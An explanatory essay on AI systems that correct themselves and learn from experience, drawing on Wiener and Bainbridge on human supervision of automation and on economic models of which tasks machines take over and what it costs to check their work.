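# AI systems that learn from experience and the shift of human work toward planning and control

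## Machines that learn from their errors, and the human tasks of planning and control

Some AI systems can detect and repair errors in their own work, and some also store what they learn from the repair and use it in later work. Many of them run as agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. A common expectation, older than AI itself, is that machines will take over carrying out the work while people set the goals, check the results and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists were studying this arrangement in process plants and on flight decks decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

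### Self-correction and learning

A firm might use software to pay its suppliers. For each invoice, the software reads the total, compares it with the purchase order and enters a payment. Suppose one supplier redesigns its form so that the total before tax appears where the total after tax used to be. A fixed program will keep reading the same spot and enter the wrong amount every month until a programmer changes the code.

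When the total and the purchase order disagree, a better system reads the page again, tries the other figures and enters the one that fits. This is self-correction, which means detecting and repairing an error within the task at hand. The payment is right, but the system keeps no record of the repair, so next month it makes the same misreading and repairs it again. If the system also stores a note that this supplier prints the after-tax total at the foot of the second page, its first reading next month is right. This is learning from experience, a lasting change in a system that comes from the results of its own earlier actions and alters how it acts later.

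In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950), who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew much the same distinction. His example of plain feedback was an anti-aircraft gun, which swings easily in warm weather, when its grease is thin, but responds more slowly in the cold. A control element measures the lag and uses it to give the gun an extra push. This lets the gun point accurately in any weather but does not change how it operates afterward. Wiener reserved the word "learning" for cases in which feedback can "change the general method and pattern of performance". One of his examples was a Dutch telephone system, built by Philips, that adjusted its service to a subscriber's past calls.

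A single formula in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, covers learning of this kind:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts the updates, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that turn an input into an output. The state s is what the system stores outside its weights, such as memories and saved procedures. The experience e includes records of actions and their results, along with any scores, corrections or examples that come from outside. The update rule U determines the new weights and stored state from the previous ones and the experience available for learning. A system that only corrects itself ends the job with the same θ and s it started with. U carries a subscript because the stored state can include the system's own learning procedures, so one update can change how later ones work.

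A lesson can therefore be stored in the model's weights or in its harness. Developers change the weights by further training, either on worked examples or by rewarding successful attempts. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour without changing the weights: instructions, stored memories, skills, tools and control code. With the weights frozen, the rule becomes Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), and only the stored state changes. The invoice system with its note works this way, as does an agent that refines its procedure for a software tool after a failed call and reuses that procedure in later tasks. Every system in the main evaluation of *Continual Learning Exam* had frozen weights, and the best of them passed just under half of the levels.

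Where a system stores a lesson matters to the people in charge of it. A clerk can open the memory file, read the note about the supplier and delete it if it is wrong. A lesson in the model's weights has no such line to delete, and it shares those weights with everything else the model can do. In 1989, researchers showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before. Continual learning means learning new tasks one after another while keeping the old ones. Notes in a harness, however, have no effect unless the control code finds them and puts them into the model's input.

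In both places, what the system learns can be no better than its feedback signal, the information about results that it uses to correct itself or to learn. The signal may be a test result, a score or a user's rating. In the invoice office, it is the purchase order. Suppose the supplier has raised its prices with the firm's agreement, but nobody has updated the order. The self-correcting system finds a mismatch, searches the page for a figure that fits better, and may replace the right amount with a wrong one. That error affects one payment, but if the system also stores the false lesson, it will repeat the error in later payments.

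A signal can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more serious example was a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Both feedback loops work as designed, and more feedback of the same kind would only make the outcome worse, because the mistake was made by whoever chose the signal. People still do much of that choosing. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an AI system grades the submissions using 16,125 criteria written by human experts.

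### Planning, execution and oversight

Choosing the machine's goal is part of planning, which means deciding what to do, how to do it, and what will count as finished. The manager of the invoice office plans when she sets the payment dates and decides how large a mismatch the firm will tolerate. Execution means carrying out the steps, in this case reading, matching and entering. Oversight, or control, means that people monitor, check and correct the machine's work and can stop it. Verification is the part of oversight that checks whether a piece of work is right, as when a clerk compares thirty payments with the original invoices. The manager delegates when she hands execution to the software but remains accountable for the payments.

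Wiener separated planning from execution by distinguishing "know-what", which determines what a purpose should be, from know-how, the skill of achieving it. He thought his fellow Americans had plenty of know-how and very little know-what, and described an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and was fascinated by its mechanism but had no particular interest in its music.

Planning involves several decisions, and a machine can take over some of them without the rest, so the division between human and machine work is less clear than the terms suggest. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents in five tiers by how much they decide. In the first tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when it updates. In the second, the agent makes those choices itself, and in the third it also applies its way of learning to unfamiliar fields. In the fourth, it designs its own investigations,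 but someone else still supplies the research problem. In the fifth, it chooses the problems too. On this scale, agents choose their approach well before they choose their goals. The ranking places two current products, Claude Cowork and Codex, in the first tier with some signs of the second, so for now people still write most of the rules by which these agents learn.

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for a person directing a machine that runs its own feedback loop. It takes two classic forms. In one, the process runs continuously, and a person checks it from time to time and intervenes when that seems necessary, for instance by changing a setting. An example is an invoice system that pays bills all night while a clerk watches the list of exceptions. In the other, the person gives an order, and the machine carries it out alone, reports the result and waits for the next order.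 An example is "Match all of March's invoices from this supplier and list the ones that fail", and most requests to a coding agent are similar.

A supervisor who watches a running process has to notice trouble in time, while one who waits for a report has to judge finished work, often from an account that the machine produced. Both forms of supervision appealed to engineers because they could automate what they were able to and leave the remaining cases to the human supervisor, without solving the whole problem of automation at once.

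### Wiener's hope and Bainbridge's ironies

Wiener expected those remaining cases to be few. In the 1954 revised edition of his book, he predicted that automatic machines would end the demand for purely repetitive factory labour within ten or twenty years of peace, and sooner in a war. He expected office work to follow, with a computing machine taking cost figures straight from the assembly line and doing most of the clerical work. People would handle extras such as letters to outside firms, though even many of those could arrive on punched cards. He considered repetitive work deadly dull and thought its end might give people the leisure they needed for a full cultural life.

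Wiener was cautious in this hope. He conceded that people might spend the leisure on things as trivial as most of what radio and film had produced, and he feared unemployment so severe that it would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". In 1954 he added that two meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic than he had been in 1950.

He gave little thought to the people who would stay in the automatic factory. Programming the machine was skilled work, but he saw it as largely a one-time job. For dangerous plants, he recommended that experts work out the response to every emergency beforehand and build it into the program, so that nothing would depend on the excited judgement of somebody on the spot.

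Nearly thirty years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what had become of the person on the spot in *Ironies of Automation*. Her five-page paper is about industrial process control, with examples from aviation. She does not mention Wiener, but her paper is the standard reply to the hope he stood for.

The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and wants to remove him from the system, but cannot automate everything. The operator is left with the tasks that were too hard to automate, which nobody designed as a job. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

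Operators need practice to stay skilled enough to take over. An experienced operator needs few actions to bring a process to a new level, and the output moves smoothly to its target. Under an inexperienced operator, it oscillates around the target, much like Wiener's gun. After months of watching, an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one. His knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because such knowledge grows only through use and feedback on how well it worked. Like a learning machine, he needs feedback, and automation cuts him off from it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Yet operators take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled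 than average.

Monitoring an automated process is also hard. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants that made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention found that people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a tireless operator could not check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the firm installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than he can. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. And if human judgement was too poor for the job, it is unclear why his view should prevail when he and the computer disagree.

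As automation improves, operators intervene less often and learn less from ordinary work, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was clearly impractical, practice on a simulator. Neither prepares operators for everything. She wrote that "no one can be taught about unknown properties of the system"; people can only practise general ways of solving problems. Written procedures can't foresee every case either, which largely defeats Wiener's plan to think out each emergency in advance.

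One of Bainbridge's lesser points applies directly to machines that repair their own errors. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide the trend until it is beyond control. In the invoice office, if the system silently repairs its misreadings every month, the clerk sees a clean list of payments and has no reason to look at the new form.

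Only part of Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants and cockpits applies to office work. Office workers also lose knowledge through disuse and find it difficult to watch for rare errors. Her points about manual dexterity and decisions within seconds hardly apply, since a clerk can think about a doubtful invoice until tomorrow, and she granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her evidence on planning is mixed. In one study she cites, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Later writers on human factors have mostly kept her conclusions. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and concludes that technology had become faster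 and more reliable while the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the point that supervisors need skill to know what to look for.

### When the supervised machine changes

Bainbridge's operator forgets things about a plant that stays much the same. The plant's undiscovered faults don't change either, so once someone finds one, trainers can add it to the simulator and use it for years. A machine that learns keeps changing, so training based on its past faults can become outdated.

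Wiener had described the effect in 1960, using programs that played checkers. A simple program gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest score. An opponent who found a trick that beat it could use the trick again. A learning program periodically reviewed past games and calculated which weighting best matched the wins, after which the old trick might fail. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the person who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the end game because they applied one strategy throughout, but Wiener saw how a second round of learning could give them a separate policy for it.

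Like the opponent, supervisors may be relying on outdated knowledge of the machine's faults. They learned those faults at step n of the update rule, and the system may now be at step n+50. Suppose the invoice clerk has learned that the software misreads one supplier's form, and checks that supplier every month. The stored note ends those errors, but the software then applies it to a second supplier, whose similar form has the total in a different place. The clerk keeps checking the first supplier, finds nothing wrong, and misses the new errors. Two firms that bought the same product in January may be supervising different systems by December. With frozen weights this is easy to miss, because the model keeps its name and version number while the stored state grows.

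Practice alone does not solve this, because a clerk can faithfully rehearse knowledge that is out of date. She also has to learn what has changed since she last looked. A harness that keeps its lessons as readable notes makes that possible, though someone has to take the time to read them. Wiener argued that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with the machines' performance, because a criticism that is right in principle is useless if it arrives after the harm.

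## Economic models of which work machines take and which people keep

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask, for each task, whether a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Until recently, a computer could take over a task only if somebody could write down the rules for it. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Autor, 2026), traces such machines back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove whatever pattern its instructions specified. Much skilled work has no such instructions because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We know more than we can tell." Economists call the knowledge that people can't put into words tacit knowledge. In the invoice office, an experienced clerk follows a rule when she compares a total with a purchase order, but her sense that a bill looks wrong is tacit knowledge, learned over years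 of seeing which bills turned out to be right or wrong.

A machine that learns from results can pick up such a skill in much the same way. Brynjolfsson (2026) bases a forecast on this in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, an essay for Time. He divides almost every valuable task into asking the right question, execution and evaluation, and argues that AI is becoming very good at execution because it learns from data and from trial and error. When something becomes cheap and abundant, value shifts to whatever people need alongside it. He therefore expects asking and evaluating to become more valuable, and many workers to become what he calls "Chief Question Officers".

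This works only if machines stay worse than people at asking and evaluating, and the point about tacit knowledge gives no reason why they should. Knowing which question to ask is itself a tacit skill. Two equations in Autor's slides show how much depends on this. With only one kind of worker, the first is

Y = C^(1−α) × L^α

Here Y is output, C is computing power, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that still need people. An extra worker adds αY/L, which grows as fast as output does, so people become more valuable as computing power grows. If machines can do every task, the equation becomes

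Y = A(C + κL)

where A is output per unit of computing power and κ is the computing power that one worker saves. An extra worker now adds Aκ, which stays the same however rich the economy becomes. Brynjolfsson's forecast assumes the first equation. Under the second, Autor notes, there is still plenty of work, but it doesn't matter whether people do it.

As long as some tasks need people, those tasks can limit the output of the whole economy. Autor reproduces a calculation by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which AI makes software production infinitely productive. Software is about 2% of GDP, so GDP rises by only about 2%.

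### Control as the work that remains

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a forecast close to Brynjolfsson's from the history of technology. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which factories took about 40 years to exploit because they had to reorganise around it. Narayanan applied the argument to jobs in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, whose job is to operate, understand and control the machine that does the heavy lifting.

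One of his reasons is that execution was never most of the work. He divides software work into deciding what to build, executing (coding and debugging), and delivering, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that execution is perhaps a third of the total. If agents did that third ten times faster and nothing else changed, a project would still take 70% as long as before, and each engineer would produce about 1.4 times as much.

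He also argues that AI does much better at tasks with verifiable results, because these provide a clear feedback signal. He expects machines to take over more and more of the building, while people move into evaluation and setting direction. He compares this to the change from rowing boats, where the rowers also steered, to modern ships, where dozens of specialists only navigate and control.

Limited reliability is another reason for people to keep supervising AI agents. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a firm could then safely give it. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so someone would have to supervise all of them. Narayanan concludes that, for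 now, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people.

His last reason is demand. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown since a famous prediction that AI would soon replace them, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

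These examples show that cheaper work can create enough demand to keep people employed. But in each of them the machine took over only part of a job, so they are weak evidence about machines that also decide and evaluate. The figure of one third is rough, and records of real coding sessions are better evidence of who makes the decisions. AI systems can also do some of the evaluation. In *Continual Learning Exam*, people wrote the grading criteria and an AI system applied them. Narayanan says the framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, breaks the historical pattern. Even then, he doubts that any single advance in a laboratory would put everyone out of work, because regulation and integrating AI into existing systems would still take years.

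### The span of control

Neither forecast estimates how many people would do the controlling, but an older model of the firm does. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) starts with the cost of matching a problem to someone who knows how to solve it. When that cost is high, production workers learn to handle the easiest or most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described the specialist's role in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

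The span of control is the number of workers that one expert can support. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a formula that amounts to

span = 1 / (h(1 − F))

F is the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and h is the time an expert spends on each referral, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. Suppose h is 0.1 and the workers, human or machine, solve 80% of problems. A hundred workers with one problem each make 20 referrals, which occupy two experts, so each expert supports 50 workers. If the workers learn to solve 95%, they make only five referrals, which occupy half of one expert's time, so each expert can support 200 workers. A machine that learns from experience raises F as it works, since each useful note about a supplier reduces the number of invoices referred to the clerk.

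The same output now needs a quarter of the supervisors. Handling Q problems takes Q × h × (1 − F) supervisors, so Q has to grow fourfold to keep them all employed. If Q grows eightfold, the economy will employ twice as many as before.

Cheaper supervision alone may not bring that much growth. If supervisors' time were the whole cost of the work, the price would fall to a quarter, and customers could buy four times as much without spending more. But if supervision is half the cost and other costs stay the same, the price falls by only 37.5%, and customers would have to quadruple their purchases in response to that smaller cut. Narayanan sees no ceiling on how much text people might want translated, but a firm has only as many invoices to pay as it receives, even if paying them becomes cheaper.

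When F is high, a small error in estimating it also changes the span a lot. If a manager assigns 200 machines to one supervisor but they actually solve only 90% of problems, the supervisor gets twice as many referrals as she has time for. And h may not stay at 0.1, because the remaining referrals are problems that a better machine could not solve. If each takes four times as long, the span falls back to 50.

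In *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, written before generative AI, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) reviewed the early empirical work and judged that it had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

### Who gains when machines join the hierarchy

In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can use machines at either level of the hierarchy. People differ in knowledge, meaning the share of problems they can solve, while all machines have the same knowledge. Autonomous machines can work on problems themselves or give advice, while non-autonomous machines can only advise people. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource.

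Who gains from autonomous machines depends on how much the machines know. Ide and Talamàs call a machine "basic" if it knows about as much as people who did routine work before AI. Basic machines compete with those people and lower their wages. The best experts move from human teams to supervising machines, firms promote their most able workers to replace them, and the workers who aren't promoted get help from weaker experts. People move from routine work to problem-solving, much as Brynjolfsson and Narayanan expect, but those who can't make the move may be worse off.

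By contrast, an "advanced" machine has the knowledge of an expert and gives cheap advice, so firms need fewer human experts, and the least knowledgeable of them go back to routine work. The same machine could be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, because the level of knowledge that makes someone an expert differs between the two countries.

Non-autonomous machines most benefit the people who know least. These machines can't compete with people for routine work, and because some of the machines are always idle, competition drives the price of their advice to zero. The workers who use them keep the entire gain.

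Ide and Talamàs give an example in which knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is 0.5 and machines can solve 42.5% of problems. Solving their equations for this example gives the following wages, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| | No AI | Autonomous AI | Non-autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can solve no problem alone | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Person who can solve every problem | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 |

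With autonomous AI, the top expert can supervise about 3.5 machines. Each machine would solve 0.425 problems alone and one with her help, so she adds 0.575 per machine, or 2.00 in all. Total output is also higher with autonomous machines because none stand idle. Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments face a trade-off between output and equality when they regulate how autonomously AI may act.

A person with exactly the machine's knowledge always loses from autonomous AI, because firms can rent a perfect substitute. The least knowledgeable people do not always lose. When the machines solve 85% of problems, both the least and the most knowledgeable gain, and the losers are somewhere in between.

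In Ide and Talamàs's main model, everyone keeps a job because there is always more work than people and machines can do together. They also examine a version in which computing power exceeds the available work. In that version, everyone who knows less than the machine becomes unemployed, and only the most knowledgeable people keep their jobs, handling the problems the machine can't solve.

Ide and Talamàs think their distinction between non-autonomous and basic autonomous AI reconciles two sets of findings. In several experiments with AI assistants, the weakest workers gained the most, which fits non-autonomous AI. Data on job postings show fewer openings for entry-level office work and more for executives after ChatGPT appeared, which fits basic autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs already had this evidence when they wrote, so the match only weakly supports their model. Autor was harsher, describing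 the model to his students as "Formally elegant, profoundly reductive / impoverished, relevance unclear".

### Abilities that do not fit on one scale

The model reduces ability to a single number, so anyone who knows more than the machine can solve everything the machine can. Real systems beat people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore gives each problem two kinds of difficulty. A machine is better than a person at one and worse at the other, and solving a problem takes enough knowledge of both.

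The machine tries each problem first and passes the ones it fails to solve to a person. Each of these takes her as long as a new problem would, so the hierarchy saves her no time per problem, but it can help by changing which problems reach her. Her wage equals the probability that she solves a problem given that the machine has failed to solve it.

In one of their proofs, the machine and the person can both solve 10 of every 100 problems, only the machine can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. Working alone on random problems, the person would solve 30 in 100, so her wage would be 0.30. If the machine tries the problems first and refers the 60 it can't solve, she solves 20 of those, and her wage is 0.33. She earns more because the machine has removed 30 problems she could not have solved and only 10 that she could.

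Now suppose the machine learns to solve two of the problems that only she could solve and 18 that neither could. It then refers 40 problems to her, and she solves 18 of them. Her wage rises to 0.45, even though fewer problems need her help. If the machine had instead learned three of the problems that only she could solve and two that neither could, it would refer 55, she would solve 17, and her wage would fall to 0.31.

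Her wage can rise in this way only if she and the machine can't fully combine what they know. If they can, they were already solving together every problem that the machine now learns to solve alone. Her work is no longer useful on those problems, so her wage falls.

This also affects how researchers measure the human contribution. They often compare a team of people and AI with the AI alone. In the example where the wage rises to 0.45, the gap between the two shrinks from 20 problems to 18. A researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that human work had become less valuable. The model assumes that everyone has work and as much machine help as they can use, so its result about wages does not show that firms would employ as many people.

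### Machines that do not know they are stuck

Garicano's formula depends on workers knowing when they are stuck. Similarly, in *The Turing Valley*, a machine tries a problem to find out whether it can solve it. This fits many human workers reasonably well, but it fits current AI less well, because AI can give wrong answers confidently. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) write that today's systems "don't understand what they don't understand".

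Suppose a machine refers 5% of problems, solves 80% and gets the other 15% wrong without detecting the errors. A manager who counts only referrals will take F to be 0.95 and put 200 machines under one supervisor. In each round of work, ten referrals fill the supervisor's time, as the formula predicts, but 30 wrong answers go out without reaching her.

In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Garicano's model around such errors. When a machine does routine work, human workers must check everything it produces, and the cost of checking helps determine whether the firm should use the machine. The checkers' knowledge must cover at least the tasks they check, so the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable people. As the machine improves, the number of workers per senior expert first falls, because the machine replaces workers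 while the experts get about as many referrals as before. The number rises only later. Xu and colleagues hold output fixed, so their model can't show whether growing demand would lead the firm to rehire workers.

Garicano's formula still works where something outside the machine exposes its failures. In the invoice office, a mismatch with the purchase order triggers a referral no matter how confident the software is, and a failed test can do the same for code. Machines may also get better at judging their own work, which Narayanan's team counts as part of reliability. But Narayanan expects machines to take over the work that has a good outside check, so the formula is least dependable for the work he expects people to keep.

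Even when a machine correctly refers a problem to a person, the person can fail to solve it. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended, and handed control to the crew. The pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand and were confused by the many warnings, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. In these models the expert's knowledge is fixed, so they omit the decay that Bainbridge warned would occur when referrals become rare.

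Autor and Manyika therefore want tools that keep people actively working wherever they must remain as a safeguard. Their example is the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies the plane. They accept that this approach makes no sense for lifts or automatic gearboxes, which work well enough without an expert. It may also reduce total output. In Ide and Talamàs's model, output is lower when machines can only advise than when they can also work alone, although that comparison leaves out silent errors and lost skill.

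### Planning as something machines might learn

The models also leave out most of planning. Ide and Talamàs note that theirs does not explain where production opportunities come from, and in the model by Xu and colleagues the firm faces one problem per unit of time. Both models assume that somebody has already decided what the firm should work on. Machines cannot compete with people for that planning in either model, so the models are not evidence that people will keep doing it.

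A machine that learns tacit skills from results might learn this one too. The top tier of *Continual Learning Exam* is for agents that choose their own research problems. Ide and Talamàs quote a conference remark by Hadfield, who expects AI agents to hire people, design products and set prices. If machines could do all of this as well as people, Autor's α would fall towards zero, and Brynjolfsson's Chief Question Officers would lose their advantage.

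Narayanan answers that machines learn best where results can be verified, and that nobody has a clear test for creativity or for whether a research question was worth asking. This is a good reason to expect planning to change more slowly than coding. It applies less well to commercial planning, where sales and profits provide feedback, although it is slow and noisy. Such measures can mislead, as in Wiener's bottle factory, so someone would still have to choose the measure and notice when it stopped serving its purpose, but that could be a much smaller job than planning is today.

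Narayanan's second answer is political. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI did what its makers intended, and that governments should prevent it. Brynjolfsson likewise calls the future he describes a choice, and warns of a "Turing Trap" in which firms use AI merely to imitate and replace people. These are reasons to keep people in charge, but firms might not do so if machines plan more cheaply. Laws could require firms to keep people in some tasks. If a court requires a named person to approve a firm's payments, that task stays human however capable the software becomes, and α stays above zero.

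## Economic models of checking machine work

A law can require a named person to approve every payment, but that person can approve them without reading them. Careful checking takes time, and if the software is usually right, most checks find no errors. In the hierarchy models, supervisors deal with whatever reaches them, and Xu and colleagues assume that people check everything a machine produces. Other economists treat checking as a choice, where a firm decides whether to pay for it and a worker decides how much of it to do.

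### What a firm can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to machines. The expert who checks the work earns a wage w and has experience S, and t is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right. This takes a few milliseconds for a coding mistake that stops a program from compiling, and years for a venture-capital investment. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known.

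A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. These two tests divide work into four zones. The table uses invented numbers to show how 100 tasks might move between the zones as computing power grows.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 40 tasks, later 55 | Runaway risk zone: 10 tasks, later 35 |
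| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 20 tasks, later 5 | Pure tacit zone: 30 tasks, later 5 |

People can afford to verify 60 tasks throughout, while the number that machines do cheaply rises from 50 to 90. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the second number minus the first the measurability gap. At the start the gap is −10, but machines already do ten tasks cheaply that people cannot afford to verify, which puts those tasks in the runaway risk zone. The economists acknowledge this. The size of that zone is a better measure of the danger than the gap.

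Firms automate work in that zone because doing so can be profitable even when nobody checks the output. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of jobs, each error does 1,000 of damage, and a check that catches every error costs 20 per job. The check prevents an average of 50 of damage per job, which is more than it costs. But if the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, the check saves it only 5 per job, so it will skip the check. Checking saves the firm money only if it bears more than 40% of the damage.

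Catalini and colleagues call the harm that firms leave to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty output passes its tests and looks like good work until the damage appears. In their model, a firm spends more on verification when it bears more of the harm or runs more machines, and less when the machines behave better. Firms also spend less because the tools and precedents their checking produces help rivals, who pay nothing for them. Spending falls further because buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, which lets cheaper, unchecked work drive out checked work.

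### Whether checking has to stay slow

The model's conclusions are pessimistic because it assumes that computing power (K) does not affect the cost of verification. In its simplest version, doubling K doubles the share of tasks that machines do cheaply, until that share reaches 100%, but does not make checking any cheaper.

Part of this contrast is a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once somebody turns it into a test that a computer can run. Verification then covers only what machines can't yet check, so it necessarily depends on people. The model does not predict how quickly this remainder might shrink.

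Much checking also costs far less than the work itself. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the machine found it. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and they expect tamper-evident logs and tools that summarise an agent's behaviour to make more tasks affordable to check. They also expect firms to check samples, which they present as a form of rationing, but sampling is more economical than that suggests. A clerk who picks 300 payments at random and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong, whether the firm made ten thousand payments or ten million. However, her sample could still miss a single ruinous payment.

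The formula probably also overstates the cost of delay. It counts the expert's wage for the whole time until the result is known to be right or wrong, because someone remains responsible for it. But a clerk who is waiting to hear from a supplier can check other invoices. The more serious problem with delay is that errors accumulate. If the software makes 100 payments a day and suppliers take 60 days to complain, it will have made 6,000 payments before anyone learns of a fault.

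Experience may not make checking cheaper either. In an extension of the model, experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If an expert with four times a colleague's experience checks a result in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much, her check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues want society to train more experts, partly because automation removes the junior work in which people used to learn. But in this version of the model, training lowers the cost of checking only if it brings in enough experts to hold wages down.

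The most direct objection to the model is that AI can check AI, so the cost of verification would fall with the price of computing, as the cost of automation does. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility but argue that a checker built like the machine it checks will miss the same kinds of errors. If the machine produces a plausible falsehood, a checker trained on similar data will probably accept it.

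Suppose a machine gets 10 jobs in 100 wrong. An AI checker that misses a fifth of all errors lets two through. A checker with the same blind spots as the machine might miss four-fifths and let eight through. Even that checker helps if the firm changes nothing else. The danger is that the firm believes only two errors get through, and then dismisses its human checkers or gives the machine riskier work.

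Catalini and colleagues represent this danger as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which machines drift from what people intended, and assume the penalty is large. Its size must depend on how the checker works. A second copy of the same model rereading an invoice misses nearly all the errors the first copy missed, while a program that compares the payment with the purchase order misses few of them. For work that people could not feasibly check by hand, it is also fair to compare automated checking with no checking.

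### A worker who decides whether to check

Even when a firm decides that checking is worth the money, a person has to do it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and accept the output, or delegate it and check the output. If she catches an error, she redoes the task herself. The model leaves out false alarms, so checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

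In the model's standard example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Her payoff is 8 for success and −6 for failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to her. It is worth 26 to her employer. The effort of doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 5 × (1 − efficiency), or 2.5 if her efficiency is 0.5. Using the AI takes no effort.

Her average payoff is 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 if she does the task by hand and 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1 if she delegates it without checking. Delegating lowers her chance of success, which loses her 1.4 on average, but it saves her effort worth 2.5.

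Whether she checks depends on how good she is at it. Her chance of catching an error is

1 − 1 / (1 + 2ax)

where a is her checking ability and x is her effort, each between 0 and 1. Effort costs her x. Catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, since she has to redo the task and may fail at it. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. With the first small amount of effort, the chance of a catch rises at a rate of 2a, which gives a benefit of 5.6a for each unit of effort, at a cost of 1. If her ability is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, even the first glance is not worth the trouble.

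If her ability a is higher, she increases her checking effort x until (1 + 2ax)² = 5.6a. At an ability of 1, her effort is 0.68 and she catches 58% of the AI's errors.

| Efficiency 0.5 | Tasks done correctly | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates unchecked (ability below 0.18) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (ability 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

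The employer's payoff subtracts 30% of the worker's effort. In the example, the employer's minimum standard is 6.4, so a poor checker who met it by hand falls below it once she has access to AI. AI makes her better off and her employer worse off.

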